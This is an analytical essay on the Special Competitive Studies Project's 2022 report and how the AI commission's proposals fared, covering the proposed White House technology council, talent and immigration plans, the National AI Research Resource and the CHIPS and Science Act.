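# The Special Competitive Studies Project's 2022 report "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness" and the fate of the AI commission's recommendations

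## From a federal commission to a privately funded project

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a privately funded American policy organisation that advises the United States on its technological competition with China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP in October 2021 and chairs it. Ylli Bajraktari runs the organisation. On 12 September 2022 SCSP published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, which warned that the United States could lose the competition and set out an agenda for winning it.

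Schmidt and Bajraktari had previously led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission with a similar purpose that advised Congress and the President from 2018 to 2021. Many of the 2022 report's proposals came from the commission, so an assessment of what the report achieved has to start with the commission's recommendations.

### The commission and its demands

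Congress created NSCAI through section 1051 of the fiscal year 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly US defence law. The act made the commission an independent body within the executive branch, with 15 members who counted as federal employees. The secretaries of defence and commerce and the senior members of both parties on six congressional committees chose the members, according to a case history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that later sued the commission. Congress first gave NSCAI until October 2020, then extended the deadline by a year.

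Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Four other members came from companies that sell cloud computing. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. The rest included scientists, investors, a former telecommunications regulator and former defence and intelligence officials.

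NSCAI sent its *Final Report* to Congress and the President in March 2021. The commissioners judged that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and they recommended changes across most of the government. They proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, under the Vice President, to write and oversee a national technology strategy. They also wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI throughout their work by 2025. A new Digital Service Academy would train technologists for government, a civilian reserve would bring in people from industry and universities, and new immigration rules would help foreign AI specialists study, work and stay in the United States.

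The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. That meant funding domestic factories and coordinating with allies on export controls for chipmaking machines. Export controls require a government licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in American interests, but they wanted Washington to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

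NSCAI wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that reviving American chip manufacturing would cost perhaps $35 billion. They called the $40 billion they sought for AI research a modest down payment and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

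### Counting what became law

It is hard to say how much of this Congress adopted. Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*, relayed the commission's own figure of over 19 recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. In The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, put the number at 19 for the same law. Both figures come from the commission's side, and neither is reported with a total for comparison or a rule for deciding when a provision counts as the commission's.

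Congress enacted that NDAA at the start of 2021, about two months before the final report appeared. The 19 recommendations must therefore have come from the interim reports and quarterly memoranda that NSCAI had sent to Congress, so the count does not show how the final report fared.

Other claims about the commission's influence are weaker still. In September 2021 the commission announced on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", some of them already law, but many bills introduced in Congress never pass. Rigler also credited NSCAI's concerns for the State Department's new cyberspace bureau, but that claim rests on her word. According to one figure in circulation, Congress or the executive branch had carried out about 20 percent of the recommendations as of December 2024. This figure deserves little weight because it isn't clear what counts as carried out.

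Any simple tally of adopted recommendations probably also overstates the commission's success, because the easy ones go through first. Bajraktari, then NSCAI's executive director, implied as much after the final report came out. Defense Daily reported that he planned to spend the commission's remaining six months getting the "low-hanging fruit" into the next NDAA. He was relying on the White House and Congress for the bigger changes. NSCAI dissolved on 1 October 2021.

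### The same people, with private money

Schmidt announced SCSP four days later, and much of the commission's leadership joined it. NSCAI's *Staff List* names Bajraktari as executive director, Michael Gable as chief of staff, Angela Ponmakha as director of operations and Rigler as head of communications. At SCSP, Bajraktari became chief executive, Gable executive vice president and Ponmakha chief of staff, while Rigler handled the press for the 2022 report.

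Work joined the new board of advisors under Schmidt, as did Michèle Flournoy, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. The fourth adviser was Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The 2021 NDAA, which contains the 19 recommendations, is named after him.

The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the couple's private foundation, funded SCSP. SCSP modeled itself on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s with Henry Kissinger as its director. Rockefeller's group drew people from industry, universities and government, and tried to give the country a direction for the early Cold War. In a letter for the 2022 report, Kissinger recalled wanting to explain matters that "may have been hard for the government to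 tell the American people", which is a reasonable case for working outside government.

In the preface to the 2022 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote that NSCAI had "left much unfinished business", since AI was only one of a group of technologies that mattered to the rivalry with China. This undersells the commission a little, because NSCAI had already called for American leadership in eight technologies: AI, microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing, 5G wireless, robotics, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and energy storage. SCSP's priorities to 2030 were AI, new forms of computing, new networks, biotechnology, energy generation and storage, and new manufacturing methods. The clearest addition is energy generation, including nuclear fusion.

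SCSP changed the emphasis more than the list of technologies. It focused on competition with China and treated AI as one area of that competition among several, whereas NSCAI had focused on AI and treated the other technologies as associated with it.

Between October 2021 and August 2022, SCSP held four board meetings and 26 panel meetings with more than 225 experts, and its staff had more than 400 further conversations with people in business, universities, civil society and government. The six panels covered technology, economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. Taking part in these consultations shouldn't count as endorsing the report. In *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), SCSP declined to call it a "consensus" report and presented it as its staff's synthesis of what they had heard, whereas NSCAI's 15 commissioners had reached consensus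 on theirs.

### Three near-defeats and a five-year window

SCSP based its case on three technologies in which it believed the United States had nearly lost without noticing. In chips, the American share of world manufacturing had fallen to a historic low, and SCSP cited an estimate that Taiwan made 92 percent of the most advanced ones. In 5G, companies backed by the Chinese state were on course to control network equipment across much of the world, and no American firm had a product ready to compete. An American diplomatic campaign and some export controls slowed those companies. In AI, China began investing in a national plan to lead the world by 2030, and the United States had no equivalent until NSCAI wrote one four years later.

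SCSP credited two administrations and Congress with averting disaster, most recently through the CHIPS and Science Act, the August 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. But they had acted late each time, according to SCSP, because nobody in government had the job of spotting strategically important technologies and making sure the country had a plan for them.

The explanation fits some of the cases better than others. Chips and 5G both involved things that American companies could no longer supply, but AI did not. By SCSP's own estimate, the United States still held a small lead in AI. It had lacked a strategy document, and SCSP was now citing the lateness of that document, which its own people had written, as evidence.

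SCSP's wider scorecard was also mixed, with China ahead in 5G, commercial drones, offensive hypersonic weapons and lithium batteries, and the United States modestly ahead in biotechnology, quantum computing, commercial space technology and cloud computing. SCSP described these assessments as initial and acknowledged that other analysts saw the balance differently.

SCSP argued that the years 2025 to 2030 would be decisive. It said China's main military and economic plans had to succeed within the decade, before an ageing population and slower growth held it back, and that Chinese leaders who knew this might take more risks before 2030. For the worsening economic outlook, it cited a study it had commissioned from a consultancy. It also pointed to China's growing ability to invade Taiwan. It expected companies and countries to decide in those years which technology platforms the world would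 use, while the European Union and China wrote the rules for them.

The clearest reason for SCSP to publish in 2022 was the American political calendar. A new presidential term would begin in January 2025, with only one full congressional cycle before it, so work on proposals had to start in 2022 for them to be ready in time. This is a good argument for the report's timing, but much weaker evidence that the contest will be over by 2030.

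SCSP then named six challenges that the country had to meet:

1. A joint public and private process for choosing important technologies early and speeding up their development.
2. A "techno-industrial strategy", SCSP's term for government support of advanced industries combined with limits on technology and money flowing to China.
3. An American approach to governing AI, which would rely mainly on existing regulators.
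4. American leadership abroad, above all in the contest over who builds other countries' digital networks.
5. Defence, where SCSP proposed a military strategy called Offset-X for regaining a technological lead over China's armed forces.
6. Intelligence, with agencies that make better use of AI and of openly available information, and that pay more attention to foreign technology and finance.

Schmidt and Bajraktari described the report as an "initial why and what" and said the how would follow over the next year in detailed action plans. NSCAI had supplied the how at the same time as its recommendations. NSCAI's *Preface* describes Blueprints for Action that listed concrete steps for each department and agency, along with draft legislation and draft executive orders.

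This makes the 2022 report's influence harder to measure than the commission's. If a commission drafts a clause and Congress enacts it, anyone can compare the two texts. But a broad call to rebuild manufacturing or compete for influence abroad will resemble some legislation in almost any year, whether or not the report influenced it.

### Schmidt's stake in the advice

In *Playing Both Sides*, published five months before SCSP's report, Winters (2022) objected on EPIC's behalf that Schmidt was advising the government on an industry in which he had invested heavily. According to Winters, Schmidt's interests included Sandbox AQ, an AI and quantum company that grew out of Google's parent, and Rebellion Defense, which builds AI to sell to the military. Winters described SCSP as a privatised version of the commission, and complained that the commission had pressed for more AI spending without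 asking Congress for specific protections against AI's harms.

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that Schmidt and his proxies played a major role in shaping chip legislation that could directly benefit his investments. PYMNTS, citing another outlet, reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* that venture funds linked to Schmidt had made at least 57 AI investments.

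Other members of the commission besides Schmidt also had something to gain. NSCAI asked for public money to give researchers access to cloud computing, and its members included people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell it. VentureBeat quoted Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, as hoping that Congress "deeply considers the report and its recommendations".

Schmidt's financial interests were mixed, however. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* reports that in 2019, while Schmidt chaired NSCAI and warned about Chinese AI, his foundation put $17 million into an investment that the group counts among his ties to that industry. This supports a charge of inconsistency, but it makes it less likely that he shaped the advice to suit his portfolio, since an investor in Chinese AI has little to gain from tighter controls on China.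 Because Schmidt had a stake in the advice, there is good reason to look for support from people who didn't. But his stake doesn't show whether the advice was right, since a subsidy for chip factories could be both sound policy and profitable for him.

Schmidt and Bajraktari addressed the matter in one sentence of the preface, writing that SCSP was "privately funded, but it remains publicly minded and staunchly nonpartisan". The board has members from both parties, which supports the claim of nonpartisanship. But Winters had complained about money, and the preface offers only an assurance on that point. Goldman (2025) raised the worry again in Fortune, when Schmidt still chaired SCSP, describing large AI companies and the Washington establishment as "fusing interests" and asking whether the public would benefit or only those groups would.

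### What each body had to disclose

As a federal commission, NSCAI owed the public a good deal of information, but it took a lawsuit to obtain it. The commission met behind closed doors throughout its first year. In September 2019 EPIC sued under two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to hand over existing documents on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records without being asked.

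The government first argued that the commission wasn't an agency, and lost in December 2019. It then argued that a body subject to the Freedom of Information Act couldn't also be subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) rejected that argument in June. Judge Trevor McFadden wrote that the commission, like the two-faced god Janus, had to look back, by producing old records, and forward, by opening its future meetings.

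EPIC later received working-group papers, meeting materials and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). In its final report, NSCAI cited five public sessions, about 15 hours of open deliberation and more than 2,500 pages of released material as signs of its commitment to transparency, but did not mention the lawsuit.

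The disclosure rules revealed very little about Schmidt's investments. He filed a 38-page financial disclosure form, far longer than those of the other commissioners, but the government withheld every page.

SCSP has no comparable duties. Both laws apply to federal bodies, so outsiders had no legal right to attend its 26 panel meetings or to read the drafts and emails behind its report. American private foundations must file a public tax return each year, but it covers the foundation's finances, not its founder's personal holdings. The move to private funding therefore ended public access to the deliberations. It made much less difference to what the public knew about Schmidt's investments, because the federal rules hadn't made those public either.

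### Five questions for each proposal

Because the commission's counts are self-reported and SCSP's agenda is broad, the only reliable way to judge influence is to assess each proposal separately, using the same questions.

- Did the idea predate the 2022 report? Much of the agenda was NSCAI's, and the CHIPS and Science Act became law a month before SCSP published.
- Did Congress or the President enact it, through a law, an executive order or a funded programme? A bill that someone introduced and Congress never passed doesn't qualify.
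- Did the money arrive, and did anyone build the thing? Congress can authorise spending in one law and then never provide it.
- Does it still stand in late 2026? A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order in an afternoon.
- Who else was pushing for it? Where industry groups, legislators or officials wanted the same measure, SCSP's share of the credit shrinks, and it may be impossible to say by how much.

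## A White House body to set technology strategy

The Technology Competitiveness Council was the most ambitious institution that SCSP adopted from NSCAI's recommendations. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of NSCAI's 2021 final report, the commissioners complained that nobody below the President and Vice President could settle arguments about technology policy. The National Security Council (NSC) deals with security, the National Economic Council with the economy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) with science. Their positions can conflict. For example, security officials may want to keep American chips out of China, while economic officials worry about American chip designers that rely on Chinese customers.

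The Council would have had much the same members as the existing councils: the heads of the main White House offices and the relevant cabinet secretaries. A new Assistant to the President for Technology Competitiveness would have run it day to day under the Vice President. Its strategy would have started with AI, identified the technologies in which rivals were catching up, and weighed competing priorities. The existing councils would have carried on as before.

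That last point is a weakness, because a new council with the same members as the old ones could easily become one more party to the argument. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the Vice President took an interest and whether the President listened, and no law can guarantee either.

### How the Council would choose

In Chapter 1 of the 2022 report, SCSP added a method for deciding which technologies deserve national attention. After 1945, government, universities and industry funded and carried out most American research. Venture capital and what SCSP called "the crowd" (people who fund or do research outside traditional institutions) have since become important in their own right. Government now has less say over which technologies get built, so SCSP wanted a process that drew on all five groups.

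Officials would begin by scanning for emerging technologies. Banks, venture funds, universities and think tanks already do this for their own purposes, and SCSP wanted to link them in a voluntary, unclassified network. In January 2023 it published a much longer treatment, *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, which explains why private forecasters might join. Some want to help the country, while others might want protection against intellectual property theft or a chance to "advocate for regulatory changes".

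The second group may have a conflict of interest, because a fund that forecasts a great future for a technology may own shares in the companies that make it. SCSP suggested circulating anonymised summaries to protect contributors' methods, but anonymity would make it harder for readers to see who had a stake in the forecast.

Officials would then write an action plan for each chosen technology. They would assess how mature the technology was, what technical obstacles remained, and what else it needed, such as factories, supply chains, skilled workers and new regulations. The amount of government help would depend on the market. According to SCSP, the US government was the only buyer of integrated circuits until 1964, whereas a single 2004 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped start the current wave of work on driverless cars. One named person would be responsible for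 each plan.

The final step was for government to help fund the technologies, since investors tend to avoid those that need expensive hardware and take many years to pay off. SCSP wanted government to bring together venture capital, private equity, philanthropists and public funds around one sector at a time, and to take on some of the early risk. It also suggested a dedicated technology fund and a scheme to certify "trusted capital" so that young companies could avoid money from hostile states.

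### Twenty-one questions

To choose the technologies in the first place, SCSP drew up an evaluation framework of 21 questions in three equal groups. These are the main ones:

- **The technology.** Could it transform the economy, the military balance or the control of information? Would it speed up many other industries, as electricity did? Would the first country to develop it gain a lead that others would struggle to undo?
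- **The rival.** Is China ahead, or spending and organising to get ahead? Does its political or economic system favour this technology? How would it react to an American push?
- **The domestic position.** Are American companies already producing enough of an advantage on their own? Do allies have the missing expertise or materials? What is holding the technology back, and can Washington do anything about it?

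5G offers a hypothetical example. If officials had asked these questions about it in about 2015, before Washington noticed China's lead, they would have found that the technology mattered to many industries because it could connect factories, vehicles and sensors. They would also have found a lock-in effect, because once a country has installed one supplier's equipment, replacing it is very expensive.

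They would have seen state-backed Chinese companies selling network equipment across the world. Two of them, Huawei and ZTE, went on to hold almost 40 percent of the global telecommunications equipment market. They would also have found that no American company could build a complete 5G network abroad, although Ericsson in Sweden and Nokia in Finland were allied alternatives.

All three groups of answers would have justified alarm, but they wouldn't have settled whether to support the Nordic companies, pay for an American entrant or lobby other countries to keep Huawei out. The example also makes the framework look better than it is, because everyone now knows how 5G turned out. In 2022, many of the answers would have been the same for blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. It might have changed who controls information, it benefits from network effects, and China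 was investing in it. But SCSP itself wrote that an internet built on blockchain might fizzle out.

So policymakers can't use the questions alone to distinguish the next 5G from a technology that will disappoint. SCSP more or less conceded this when it told them not to look for a threshold or a particular set of answers, but to use their own judgement. In the 2023 treatment, its staff wrote that "there is no tried-and-true method" for picking a country's technology moves.

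The framework adds a checklist to expert judgement, which is useful but modest. Experts who are excited about a technology must also consider what China is doing and whether American companies need help. If they write down their answers, other people can see where they disagree and check later who was right. But two panels could give identical answers and reach opposite conclusions without breaking a rule, and a lobbyist could find a few questions to suit almost any product.

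The six fields SCSP chose using the framework mostly overlap with NSCAI's earlier list, so this example doesn't suggest that using the framework changes many people's minds.

### The objection to picking winners

Critics of industrial policy would say that no checklist can fix this process, because officials know less than investors about which technologies will work and don't lose their own money when they are wrong. They would add that the companies with the most to gain lobby hardest, and that a failing project is hard to cancel once it employs people in enough congressional districts.

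Supporters of a national technology strategy already wanted to avoid this charge. NSCAI wrote that it wasn't calling for a state-directed economy or a five-year plan. In January 2021 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended a national strategy but rejected "picking winners and losers" (CNAS, 2021).

SCSP replied that government can create a market without choosing the winners. Officials would set a demanding technical target, let companies compete and reward whoever meets it. SCSP cited Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines in ten months.

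This answer works better for companies than for technologies. Officials still have to decide to hold a contest for fusion reactors rather than something else, and Chapter 1 is meant to help them decide. Warp Speed was also an unusually easy case. Everyone agreed on what the country needed, and the government spread its risk across several vaccine candidates that its own officials had selected.

SCSP argued more convincingly elsewhere in the report that companies don't bear all the consequences of a national weakness. Moving chip production to Asia made good business sense for each firm but left the country as a whole exposed. That justifies some intervention, but it doesn't show that officials will intervene in the right places.

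If the White House body will sometimes choose the wrong technologies, it needs a way to stop pursuing them. SCSP's 2023 treatment offers five questions for checking on a plan under way: whether it has one capable leader, the right participants, enough money, an ambitious timetable and regular reporting. None is about whether the technology is still worth pursuing, which seems to me the most serious gap in the design.

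### Where the process would live

SCSP wanted the new body to coordinate government and business, provide analysis and carry out the action plans. *A Competitiveness Agenda*, the report's summary chapter, notes that these jobs needn't all be done by one organisation and considers three options for where to house them.

The first option was to put the body in the executive branch. A president could create it by executive order, as Bill Clinton did with the National Economic Council in 1993, but a successor could abolish it just as quickly. Congress could make it more durable by establishing it in law, as it did with the National Security Council in 1947. Congress could also set up its own agency, like the Congressional Research Service, which could analyse and share information but couldn't carry out policy. A public-private body couldn't carry out policy either, but it would offer companies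 neutral ground and could outlast any one administration.

In a footnote to the 2022 report, SCSP suggested pairing the Council with an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare American technology with that of other countries. By January 2023, SCSP firmly recommended this. The Office would sit outside the White House, away from daily politics, and keep its analysts when presidents changed. It would identify the important technologies. The Council's staff would then draft the action plans, oversee the appointment of a manager for each, and use the President's authority to get departments to act. The Office alone couldn't make anyone act, and the Council alone would probably spend its time on urgent matters.

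SCSP argued that existing bodies couldn't set technology strategy. The NSC has direct access to the President, but crises crowd out its long-range work, and its staff hesitate to meet companies regularly for fear of seeming to favour some of them. OSTP advises more than it leads, and the research institute that supports it had only 40 full-time staff in 2020. CNAS (April 2021) had likewise found the NSC, the National Economic Council and OSTP not fully equipped to run a technology strategy. Its finding is weaker corroboration than an independent one would be, because two of SCSP's four advisers were Flournoy, who co-founded CNAS, and Work, who once ran it.

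To its credit, SCSP preferred the Council and the Office to another model it compared, an independent, privately funded organisation, which is a fair description of SCSP itself. It also admitted that even a law might not protect the Council, since presidents have wide discretion over how they use White House offices.

### Two bills and a set of plans

By June 2022, three months before SCSP's report appeared, members of Congress had introduced H.R. 8027 to create the Council and S. 4368, the American Technology Leadership Act, to create the Office. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, the same month that SCSP published its full case for the two bodies. Senators proposed the Office again later that year in the Global Technology Leadership Act, which also failed to become law.

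Some of the analysis went ahead without the Office. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA) produced a report on using data to show where the country needs to invest in critical technologies. This was close to the work SCSP intended for the Office, but there was no Council to turn the findings into action plans.

SCSP could write plans itself, and had promised to do so within a year. It delivered at least the first on time, publishing a plan for American leadership in fusion energy by 2030 with the January 2023 treatment. SCSP believed the United States was already ahead in fusion, so the choice fits the aim of acting early, before a rival takes the lead. It was also a large bet on a technology that had yet to supply any commercial power. A plan from a private organisation binds nobody, whereas the process in Chapter 1 would give a named official authority and a budget.

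In May 2024 SCSP published a follow-up report, *Vision for Competitiveness*. It kept the 2025 to 2030 window and essentially the same six fields, and still presented fusion as the main hope for energy. It widened the list of adversaries from China to an "Axis of Disruptors" that also included Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The bigger change was SCSP's attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. SCSP now wanted the government to identify and remove whatever might stop the United States from building it, and to invest in protection against misuse and loss of control. It also called for heavy investment in a few large national programmes and for a special White House adviser on economic security. The adviser's job would be narrower than that of the Council, which was supposed to reconcile economic policy with security and science.

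### The 2026 task force

The latest candidate for the Council's role is the "Super Intelligence Force", which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) identifies two of its four leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Trump said the force would coordinate the federal government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead, which sounds like part of NSCAI's proposal.

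The differences are larger, though. The force covers only AI, whereas the Council was supposed to compare AI with biotechnology, energy and other fields and decide which needed help. The Vice President was to be in charge of the Council so that he or she could settle disputes between economic and security officials, and an intelligence chief and a consumer regulator are an odd pair for that job. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. That is a broader range than SCSP's network of investors and forecasters, and it suggests that the force is partly meant to deal with public worry about AI.

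Trump didn't say what powers the force would have or outline specific actions or oversight, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. He also didn't announce it as the product of a law, so it lacks the permanence that SCSP wanted from Congress. As announced, it is a coordinating group for one technology, but it could grow into something like the Council if Trump gave it a wider remit, a strategy to write and its own analysts.

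## Skilled people, research computing and chips

Even a well-run Technology Competitiveness Council would have needed engineers, computers and factories to carry out its plans. In Chapter 2 of the 2022 report, SCSP proposed a techno-industrial strategy to supply them. The strategy aimed to get new technologies into wide use faster and to end the country's most dangerous forms of dependence on China. SCSP split the work into five parts. "Pipes" covered digital networks and data, "people" covered education and immigration, and "production" covered the supply of chips, batteries and rare earth minerals. "Preserve" covered protecting the dollar's role as payments become digital, and "pushback" covered export controls and investment limits aimed at China.

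### Scholarships instead of an academy

In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised more than $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and teaching. The main proposal in NSCAI's *The Talent Competition* (2021) was a second such act. Over five years it would have paid for 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts in science and engineering. Students would have received free tuition, room and board, plus a yearly stipend of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for doctoral students. NSCAI put the cost at $7.2 billion.

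NSCAI cited the rise in the number of college students, from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, as evidence that the original act had worked. The act can't explain all of that growth, because the large postwar generation reached college age in the same decade.

SCSP repeated the proposal in 2022 without a new cost estimate, and supporters have kept asking for it since. McKenzie (2024) reported in October 2024 that advocates were preparing a proposal for the next administration. Four months later, more than 70 scientists, executives and former officials backed a modern version of the 1958 act, according to Axios' *Science and tech leaders unveil US action plan* (2025). By March 2026, at least one group was asking for less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Winning the Talent Race* (2026) cites the 1958 act as a precedent but asks for a national strategy to find and develop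 talented schoolchildren.

The US Digital Service Academy was a more unusual idea. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* described it as an accredited university, funded with public and private money, that would train civilians for every federal department as the five military academies train officers. Schmidt had been promoting it since July 2020, when, according to MeriTalk's *AI Commission Officials Pitch Digital Services Academy Proposal*, he called it a "very modest proposal", though it meant founding a university and a new federal agency to manage it.

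NSCAI's own diagnosis also raises a doubt about the academy. The commissioners concluded that the difficulty of doing meaningful work with modern tools in government was a bigger obstacle to recruiting technologists than pay. An academy would send more young graduates into the same offices. NSCAI addressed this by also proposing specialist career tracks, better software and a "Digital Corps" in each department to manage technical careers. In Chapter 2, SCSP kept the academy but left out those reforms, without which the academy would probably work least well.

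Work said in 2021 that the commission had received "extraordinary support" from Congress, according to Federal News Network, but that support didn't extend to building a university. When SCSP published its report, the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2023 NDAA contained a Defense Department scholarship called the "Cyber and Digital Service Academy", which Congress enacted in December 2022. The programme has no campus. Students attend existing universities and then owe the Defense Department a period of work, whereas NSCAI's academy would have served all departments. SCSP had already written that scholarships couldn't meet the demand and that the country needed an established academy, so it would be odd to count the programme as a success for the proposal.

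Congress did take up a smaller NSCAI proposal, that departments have their own offices for recruiting digital talent. The fiscal 2022 NDAA provided for a digital talent recruiting officer, according to the Future of Defense Task Force's *Future of Defense Taskforce Implementation Report* (2023).

### Immigration

NSCAI's immigration proposals were bolder than its education ones. NSCAI wanted Congress to grant permanent residence to any foreigner who earned a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in the field and posed no security risk. It also wanted to raise the annual limit on employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000. Fewer than half of these green cards go to the workers themselves, because their families count against the same limit.

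SCSP was less specific. It asked for faster green cards in strategic industries and a new "Innovator" visa. It also praised a plan, co-written by Schmidt for a magazine that summer, to attract a million "tech superstars". It wanted to keep screening out Chinese applicants with links to the military.

Congress came closest to acting on skilled immigration in February 2022, before SCSP had published anything, when the House passed a bill that would have exempted people with science and engineering doctorates from the green-card limits. Negotiators then dropped the exemption from what became the CHIPS and Science Act.

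The Biden administration did what it could without Congress. In 2021, as NSCAI had asked, it revived a programme that lets foreign entrepreneurs stay while they build a company. In early 2022 it issued guidance that made it easier for people with advanced degrees in important technical fields to apply for a green card without an employer's sponsorship. Both steps predate the 2022 report. A later administration could easily narrow them, because they rest on regulation and guidance.

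SCSP asked for more H-1B visas, the main temporary visas for skilled workers, so that new chip factories could hire foreign engineers. But in September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. A large chipmaker might pay that for a few key engineers, but a start-up or university would find it much harder.

### A research cloud on donated computers

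The proposal for shared research computing has done much better. University researchers can't afford the computers that AI companies use, and NSCAI worried that this "compute divide" would leave companies to decide what gets studied. Its *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) proposed a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers and students computing time, datasets and technical help. The government would rent capacity from cloud companies instead of building its own data centre. NSCAI suggested starting at $30 million a year, plus company contributions.

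SCSP made the same proposal under another name, the National Research Cloud. It cited NSCAI's page on the subject and a Stanford paper whose title, as Stanford HAI gives it, uses both names. SCSP's main change was to include small companies as users alongside academics and non-profit groups.

By then Congress had, at NSCAI's suggestion, used the fiscal 2021 NDAA to order a task force to plan the resource. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) delivered its plan four months after SCSP's report. According to MeriTalk, the task force requested $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, roughly 14 times NSCAI's starting figure.

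Congress didn't provide that money, and a bill to establish the resource lapsed in January 2025. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, went ahead with a pilot in 2024. According to NSF, the pilot has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students, with help from 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

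The donations made the pilot possible, but it is small. One partner offered a million hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. About 114 chips running without a break would supply that in a year, while companies train their best models on tens of thousands. A researcher can use a share of the donated time to test a method or study a smaller model, but nobody could use it to build a rival to the leading systems. It therefore narrows the compute divide much more for students and small laboratories than at the frontier.

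Relying on donated services also lets companies choose what to offer, and researchers who learn on one firm's platform may stay with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all had people on NSCAI, gave away services in the pilot. That weakens the charge that the commissioners were seeking public spending for their own firms, though free services are also a good way to attract future customers.

The resource is now becoming permanent. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reported in August that NSF would begin with 10 regional hubs and intends to set them up through partnerships that include state and local governments. In September NSF created an operations centre to widen access to computing, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Jamison (2026),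 in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reported that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it together. Both universities had a member on the task force.

NSF also plans to give start-ups and small businesses access, which would bring the resource closer to SCSP's version. So NSCAI's idea is a funded programme that has survived a change of president, but it is a fraction of the size its planners thought necessary.

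### Chip factories

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, too early for SCSP's report to have influenced it. Congress had already authorised subsidies for chip factories in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, before NSCAI's final report came out, but it didn't fund them until the 2022 Act. Chip companies had lobbied hard for the subsidies, and members of both parties had sponsored them since 2020.

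Congress provided about $52 billion. Of that, $39 billion was for factories (Schmidt and Work had estimated $35 billion) and most of the rest was for research. Congress also added a 25 percent tax credit on companies' investments in chip plants.

The science half of the Act went worse. NSCAI had wanted a separate National Technology Foundation, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year, to turn research into products. Congress instead authorised about $20 billion over five years for a new technology directorate inside NSF. It then funded NSF far below the authorised level, providing about $9 billion of the $15.6 billion in fiscal 2024.

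SCSP's own contribution was a list of things to do after the Act:

- **Longer support.** SCSP wanted incentives, especially tax breaks, to last through 2030. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit to 35 percent but kept the rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026.
- **More workers.** SCSP cited a possible shortage of 70,000 chip workers and thought the Act's $200 million for training was only a start. In August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit organisation that was to run the national chip research centre and its workforce programme.
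- **Help for start-ups.** SCSP wanted to make it cheaper and faster for young companies to go from a prototype to mass production, because it thought a start-up might well make the next breakthrough in computing. Most of the factory money went to large, established manufacturers.

The new factories are the best evidence for the Act. SCSP wrote that the United States made no leading-edge chips in 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and Intel started production there with its newest process in 2025. Scissors (2025), in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy*, calls the Act "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment". This praise is more credible because it comes from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Scissors also lists waste, corruption and distorted markets among the known drawbacks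 of industrial policy.

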